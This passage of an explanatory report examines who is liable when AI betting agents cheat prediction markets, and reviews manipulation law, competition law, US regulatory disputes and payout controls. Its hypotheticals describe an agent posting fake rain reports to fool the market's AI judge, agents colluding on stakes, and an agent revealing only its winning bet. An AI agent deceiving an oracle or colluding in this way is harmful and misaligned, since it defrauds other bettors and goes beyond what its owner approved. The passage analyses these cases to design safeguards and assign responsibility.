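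The test also needs a market that the examiner can copy. Some AI services make this difficult because they don't reliably give the same answer twice. Identical copies agreed in 94–98% of calls when Tran and Yu ran the models themselves, but in only 23–45% through OpenAI's service. These disagreements don't bias the test, but the examiner needs more runs to get a clear result.

When owners are anonymous, these tools may show that two accounts act together without showing why. The accounts could have the same owner, belong to a cartel or run on the same model. Identity checks would help reveal shared owners, but Sirolly and colleagues note that collusion outside the market is hard to identify even on exchanges that carry out such checks. Tracing the money can also fail, because the public trail stops when funds pass through a cryptocurrency exchange such as Binance. The exchange may know whose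 account it was, but outside researchers have no legal power to make it disclose the owner.

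## Who is responsible, and who can stop a payout?

A court or regulator, unlike an outside researcher, can order a cryptocurrency exchange to name the owner of an account. Knowing the owner doesn't settle who is to blame, because the agent may have cheated without instructions, and other people built or ran the systems that let it succeed. If the contract has already paid out, it may also be impossible to recover the money.

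### Six parties and one false verdict

Suppose the rain pool holds $1,100, with $600 on Yes, and Friday stays dry. An agent has $100 on Yes. Its owner told it to maximise profit and gave it access to the web. The agent has learned that the market's AI judge reads local news sites, so it posts several reports of heavy rain. The judge declares Yes and the contract pays the agent $183.33. A bettor with $100 on No, who should have received $220, gets nothing.

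| Party | Argument for blaming it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | It set the goal, supplied the money and kept the profit | It never asked for false reports |
| The agent's developer | It let the agent post online without approval | The owner chose the goal and the market |
| The model provider | Its model wrote reports that it should have refused to write | The request looked routine, and the terms of use ban fraud |
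| The market operator | It approved a question that named no rain gauge | Its terms warned that verdicts are final |
| The contract's authors | They left bettors no way to object | The code works exactly as they described it |
| Whoever runs the oracle | It accepted reports from unknown sources | It followed the market's rules |

All six defences could be partly true. Even if the owner repaid the whole $183.33, the No bettors would still be $916.67 short, because that money is with other Yes bettors, who did nothing wrong.

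Software is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine the agent, and a court has to look for fault in a person or company. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A malfunction on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had let B2C2's trading program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test suited B2C2's program, which always responded to the same input in the same way, but it is a poor test for a learned model, whose developer may not know what strategy the model will find.

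Developers of general-purpose code have some protection in the United States. In 2023, a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit by people who had bought fraudulent tokens on Uniswap, a blockchain exchange. She declined to hold the developers of its trading code responsible for what strangers had sold through it. A developer who also runs a pool, collects its fees and can change its rules would have a weaker defence.

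New EU rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover money lost on a bet.

The market operator can close some of these gaps before betting opens by requiring every owner to accept responsibility for whatever their agent does and to back that promise with a deposit. It would first have to identify the owners, which many blockchain markets don't do.

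### What the accused must have intended

Laws against manipulation differ in how much a prosecutor must prove about the accused's state of mind. The table covers the rules most likely to matter to a betting agent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, enforces the first four.

| Rule | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on price manipulation | Creating an artificial price | Specific intent to create that price |
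| US ban on manipulative and deceptive devices (CFTC Rule 180.1) | Fraud, false statements and manipulative schemes | Intent or recklessness |
| US ban on disorderly trading at the close | Disrupting a registered exchange in its closing period | Intent or recklessness |
| US ban on spoofing | Making a bid or offer on a registered exchange and planning to cancel it | Intent to cancel |
| EU market abuse rules | Trades that give false signals or hold a price at an artificial level, without a legitimate reason | None, for an administrative penalty |
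| British offence of cheating at gambling | Cheating, including interference with the event | A deliberate act, but not dishonesty |

In American law, recklessness is more than carelessness. The CFTC adopted a court's definition, which is conduct so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. An owner who reads the agent's log, sees that it earns most of its profit by posting weather reports, and leaves it running could well meet that standard, while an owner who never opens the log might not.

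The difference between American and EU law matters most when an agent learns to cheat by itself, for example by buying bitcoin just before settlement without its owner's knowledge. An American prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone intended to create an artificial price. EU rules on crypto-assets ban trades likely to hold a price at an artificial level, unless the trader has a legitimate reason, so a regulator could act without showing what the owner intended.

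Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a March 2026 advisory in which CFTC staff confirmed that the ban on manipulative and deceptive devices, including insider trading, applies to prediction markets. Rule 180.1 would cover the false weather reports if the CFTC has authority over the pool, which is uncertain for reasons explained below.

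Exchanges also have duties that apply regardless of intent, such as not listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, CFTC staff warn in their advisory that the risk may be higher when one person or a small group, such as a referee, can decide the result. Staff also expect exchanges to monitor trading in real time, investigate anomalies and discipline offenders. PTG (2026), a group of trading firms, argued in comments to the CFTC that regulators should begin with contracts that are hard to manipulate and settle them on objective, verifiable data. Such a rule would stop the false weather reports before anyone had bet.

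### When agents hold back together

Competition law generally punishes agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and the Supreme Court has said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation, but it lets a firm adapt independently to what its rivals do.

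If the two agents in the earlier pool example learned separately to stake the cartel's $250 each instead of the competitive $433, their owners have probably not broken these laws. If the owners agreed on the $250 in an email, the case against them is much stronger. A contract that fines members for overbetting would be written proof of the agreement.

Traders can commit an offence by agreeing to withhold bids or offers. In 2015, four large banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to fix prices in the market for dollars and euros. Their traders had used a private chat room and sometimes agreed to withhold bids or offers to protect each other's positions. A New York jury later acquitted three of the traders, so the guilty pleas are a weaker precedent than they appear. It is also unclear whether a court would treat bets in a pool as trade that competition law protects.

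Messages between agents, such as the proposals to act together in one of Tran and Yu's experiments, are harder to classify. A court would have to decide whether two programs can form an agreement on behalf of owners who never read the messages. The US Federal Trade Commission can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, but it too would have to attribute the invitation to a person or company.

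Owners who use the same service may find it harder to claim ignorance. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged agencies that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court could presume an agency had taken part in collusion if it knew about the message and didn't publicly distance itself from it. A betting service that told its customers it was capping every agent's stake at $250 could put them in the same position.

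### European duties on automated trading

EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, limit the orders those programs can send, keep records and tell their regulator that they trade this way. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, a control known as a kill switch. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

These rules cover firms that trade financial instruments, so they may not apply to a hobbyist whose agent bets on an election. The EU's list of financial instruments includes derivatives on climatic variables, so the rules could cover a contract on rainfall. In Britain, a market in bets on sport or politics normally needs a gambling licence instead. The British offence of cheating at gambling would cover somebody who pours water into a rain gauge used to settle a bet, even if the bet loses.

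A kill switch works poorly in a commit-reveal pool with locked stakes. On an exchange, it cancels the agent's open orders and the owner gets most of its money back. In the pool, the bet is already binding, and switching off the agent before it reveals a winning bet would forfeit the money. The owner therefore needs a separate program that can reveal existing bets but cannot place new ones.

### American rules in December 2026

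The CFTC and most US states disagree about who regulates prediction markets. The CFTC treats event contracts as swaps, a class of derivative it regulates, while those states regard many of them as illegal gambling. Sports contracts are the main cause of the conflict. They reportedly make up more than 85% of Kalshi's trading volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*.

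Federal appeals courts disagree on whether sports contracts are swaps. The Third Circuit found that the contracts before it likely were, while the Sixth and Ninth Circuits found the opposite (National Law Review, *CFTC Draws the Line Between Event Contracts and “Casino-Style Gambling Products”*). All three courts were considering temporary orders, so none of these rulings settles the law. On 3 November, a Second Circuit panel refused to temporarily protect Kalshi and Coinbase from gambling regulators in New York and Connecticut (Keely, 2026, *2nd Circ. Denies Kalshi, Coinbase Enforcement Shields*).

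The CFTC continued to assert its authority on 5 November, when it announced that exchanges generally may not exclude customers because of where in the United States they live. It gave exchanges 30 days to lift such restrictions or explain why they couldn't. Lowenstein Sandler's *FinTech Five* (2026) reports that 43 state attorneys general and the District of Columbia then urged the CFTC to withdraw its proposal to classify sports contracts as swaps. They also objected that the CFTC has only one serving commissioner and so lacks a quorum. An exchange that follows the CFTC's instruction could therefore face legal action from a state.

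A sealed pool is hard to classify as either a swap or gambling. An interim CFTC rule excludes a product from the definition of a swap if a state or tribe has licensed the provider and regulates the product as gambling, and if customers don't trade it on an exchange. A pool isn't an exchange, but one that runs as unlicensed software would fail the licence condition. Federal law lets ordinary people trade swaps only on a registered exchange, and if the pool's bets aren't swaps, state gambling laws may apply. Running on a blockchain doesn't avoid the problem, since in 2022 the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million for offering event contracts without registering.

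Other recent measures concern data, customers and the choice of contracts:

| Measure | Status | Relevance to betting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Review of contracts that may be against the public interest | Proposed in June 2026 | It would define "gaming" and clarify when a contract involves a restricted activity |
| Reporting of data on event contracts | Final on 23 November, in effect from 29 January 2027 | Exchanges and brokers must report under permanent rules |
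| Marketing, customer funds and gaps in money-laundering controls | Proposed on 3 December, open for comment for 60 days | Customers who trade without a broker would get similar protection to those who use one |

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) sets out the June proposal. The reporting rule replaces temporary staff letters in use since 2017, according to CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*. The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026) describes the 226-page December proposal, which would ban paid promoters from hiding their ties to a platform and require clearinghouses to keep customers' money separate from their own.

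These measures regulate exchanges, clearinghouses and brokers. In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded registered firms that their existing duties still apply when they use AI, including AI bought from another company. The advisory doesn't resolve who is responsible when an unregistered person's agent cheats in an unregistered pool.

Exchanges do much of the daily enforcement. Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Kalshi had investigated and flagged more than 400 suspicious trades by mid-May, over twice the total for all of 2025. That is more than five times the monthly rate for 2025. Some of the increase must come from trading volume, which had more than tripled in six months, and some probably from closer scrutiny. Reuters also reports that Kalshi banned three congressional candidates for betting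 on political inside information.

An exchange that knows who its customers are can ban them and refer cases to the CFTC. But Joseph Grundfest, a former commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Reuters that it is often very difficult to find out who had inside information about an event. A sealed pool with anonymous accounts would have the same difficulty, and it would also be unable to identify a customer to ban.

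### The defence that the code allowed it

Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a blockchain trading platform, in October 2022. He traded with himself in contracts on Mango's own token and bought the token on other exchanges, which drove up the price that Mango's oracle read. The software then treated his contracts as valuable collateral and let him borrow other users' money against them. Eisenberg defended this as a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

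Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that New York was the right place for the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that this left the Justice Department to decide whether to retry Eisenberg on those charges. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had told Mango anything false. The platform had no terms of service, it valued the collateral automatically, and nothing in its "borrow" function required a user to repay.

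Despite the acquittal, the ruling gives the defence only limited support. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge treated Mango's code as relevant to conduct on Mango, but not as an excuse for the alleged manipulation of the token on other exchanges. He judged that conduct by its effect on the wider market.

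Prosecutors appealed the acquittal in a brief filed on 22 December 2025. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports their argument that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. The prosecutors also compared Mango's software to the programs banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could change or pause the platform, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. Even without the appeal, the acquittal wouldn't be settled law for designers and bettors, because one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts.

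In a betting pool, the same distinction would separate cheating inside the contract from cheating outside it. An agent that commits to both Yes and No in a pool like ShadowMarket, then opens only the winning bet, does something the code allows. If no rule requires bettors to open every bet, a prosecutor would have to find some other false statement or deception. An agent that plants false weather reports or pushes up the price of bitcoin affects people and markets outside the pool, and the pool's code doesn't give it permission to do that.

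Clear terms would help with the first kind of cheating. The operator could require every bettor to promise to open all their bets and use only one account, so that breaking the promise might count as fraud or breach of contract. But the terms have to bind the agent's owner. If the agent joins by calling the smart contract directly and nobody sees the terms, the operator may be unable to prove that the owner agreed to them.

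### Liability without a company

A pool's operator may be a company or a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group of token holders who vote on how to run the software.

The CFTC tested whether it could hold a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) responsible in its case against Ooki DAO. A company called bZeroX had offered leveraged trading through a blockchain protocol without registering, then handed control to the DAO. The CFTC said the company's founders had presented the transfer as a way to protect the business from regulators. In September 2022, the company and its founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO.

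The court let the CFTC deliver the lawsuit through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. It treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued even though it isn't registered as a company. In June 2023, the court banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

This was a default judgment. The DAO never appeared, so the court ruled without hearing the best arguments on the other side. The case establishes that operating without a company doesn't guarantee immunity, but leaves open how much an individual token holder might owe. In its settlement with the founders, the CFTC took the view that anyone who votes with their tokens is a member and personally liable for the group's debts. One of its commissioners dissented, partly because this would penalise people for voting.

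In March 2023, a federal court in California let users of the same protocol who had lost money in a hack pursue a similar theory in a private lawsuit, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership. Partners can be liable for all of a partnership's debts, not just their own share. If courts applied that theory to a betting pool, someone with $50 of voting tokens could face a claim for a much larger sum. Agents that vote on a pool's rules could expose their owners to the same risk.

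### Ways to stop or correct a payout

A lawsuit takes months or years, so a pool also needs its own way to correct errors. Each control in the table gives somebody a power they could abuse.

| Control | Error it can correct | Power it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute window | A false result that someone notices before payment | Any objector can delay the winners' money |
| Bond for objections | Frivolous or careless disputes | Richer parties can afford to object when poorer ones can't |
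| Emergency pause | A bug or theft in progress | The people with the keys can hold back honest payments |
| Human appeal | A mistaken or manipulated verdict | The reviewers can choose who gets the pool |
| Reversal after payment | A false result discovered too late | Someone can take back money that winners thought was theirs |

A longer dispute window catches more errors at little cost in a small pool. Suppose there is a 20% chance each hour that somebody notices a false result. A two-hour window would catch 36% of errors, a 12-hour window 93% and a 24-hour window 99.5%. These figures assume that somebody is checking the results. At 5% annual interest, holding the $1,100 pool for a day costs bettors 15 cents in total. The delay matters more to an agent that would otherwise reuse its winnings every few minutes.

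Bonds that grow as a dispute continues are easier for small bettors to afford than a flat $750 bond. Reality.eth, an oracle on Ethereum, requires anyone who changes an answer to put up at least twice the previous bond. If the first bond is $10, a bettor who is owed $220 can object for $20. But after seven doublings the bond is $1,280, so a rich opponent can still raise it beyond what the bettor can afford. Reality.eth therefore allows a market to have an arbitrator, whom people can pay to decide the answer.

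Pauses are useful when money is about to leave the contract, but a badly designed pause could be a way to steal. Suppose Yes has won the $1,100 pool, and a bettor who staked $250 of the $600 on Yes holds the pause key. That bettor reveals its own bet first, then pauses the contract until the reveal deadline has passed. If the other Yes bets no longer count, it collects $1,100 instead of $458.33. To prevent this, the code should extend every deadline by the length of the pause. It should also require several independent people to approve a pause, end the pause automatically after a day or two, and give the approvers no power to redirect the money.

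Anyone who holds such a key may also be easier to sue, as the prosecutors' argument about Mango suggests. This risk could tempt developers to leave out safety controls. In 2024, a US appeal court ruled that the government could not impose sanctions on certain contracts of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency, because nobody could own or alter them. The ruling concerned one sanctions law and does not exempt people who write unalterable contracts from other laws.

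Appeals to a human panel can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose an AI judge is wrong 2% of the time and the panel reverses 90% of its false verdicts. If the losers always appeal and the panel also overturns 1% of correct verdicts, the final error rate is 1.2%. If it overturns 3% of correct verdicts, the rate is 3.1%, which is worse than having no appeals. An appeal should therefore cost enough to discourage people who know they lost, and the reviewers should need strong evidence to overturn a verdict. The reviewers also need to have no bets in the pool, which is hard to verify if bets are secret and accounts are anonymous.

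Reversing a payout is the most difficult control because the winners may have spent or moved the money. A blockchain's participants can agree to change its rules to restore lost funds, as Gnosis Chain's did to recover $9 million after a hack, according to DL News. They are unlikely to do so for a $1,100 pool. Negotiation sometimes works. Eisenberg returned about $67 million to Mango after its token holders voted to accept a deal, although this didn't prevent his prosecution.

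Even if a pool's operator cannot stop a payout, the company that issued the token may be able to. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at any address, including a pool's contract. A court order to Circle could block a payout even if the contract's authors gave up all control. Freezing the tokens doesn't return the money to the right bettors, and Circle's power to do so leaves every bettor in a USDC pool dependent on a company that may have no part in the market.

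### The case for irreversible payments

Final settlement protects winners because nobody can be bribed, threatened or hacked into changing the result afterwards. If a reviewer who can reverse payouts would take a $50,000 bribe, every pool larger than that becomes a target, even when the first verdict was correct. Final settlement also lets agents reuse their winnings immediately, and bettors don't have to guess whether somebody will step in later, as traders on Polymarket now do.

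Relying on automatic verdicts is also cheaper for small pools. If these verdicts are wrong 2% of the time, they misdirect an average of $22 from a $1,100 pool. Paying a person $50 to check each verdict would cost more than that, even if the person never made a mistake. At that error rate, the check saves money only in pools above $2,500.

Courts may hold an operator to a promise that trades are final. In the Singapore case, Quoine reversed the trades the day after they took place, although its terms described filled orders as irreversible. The Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract, even though the prices were obviously far from the market rate. An operator that wants to correct mistakes should therefore reserve that power in its terms before betting opens.

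An operator could instead let false payouts stand and use a fund to compensate the bettors who should have won, but this can reward cheating. Suppose an agent adds $100 to each side of the $500/$500 pool, which normally earns it nothing, and then plants evidence that causes a false verdict. The pool pays $200 for its bet on the declared side, and the fund later pays $200 for its bet on the true side, so the agent makes a $200 profit. Even if the fund refunded only the losing stake, the agent would make $100.

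A better arrangement for a large pool is to hold the money until people have had time to object and appeal, then make a final payment. The reviewers' power would then end at a fixed time, and nobody would have to recover money from innocent winners. A false verdict discovered only after the payment would still stand, and the losing bettors would have to sue whoever caused it.
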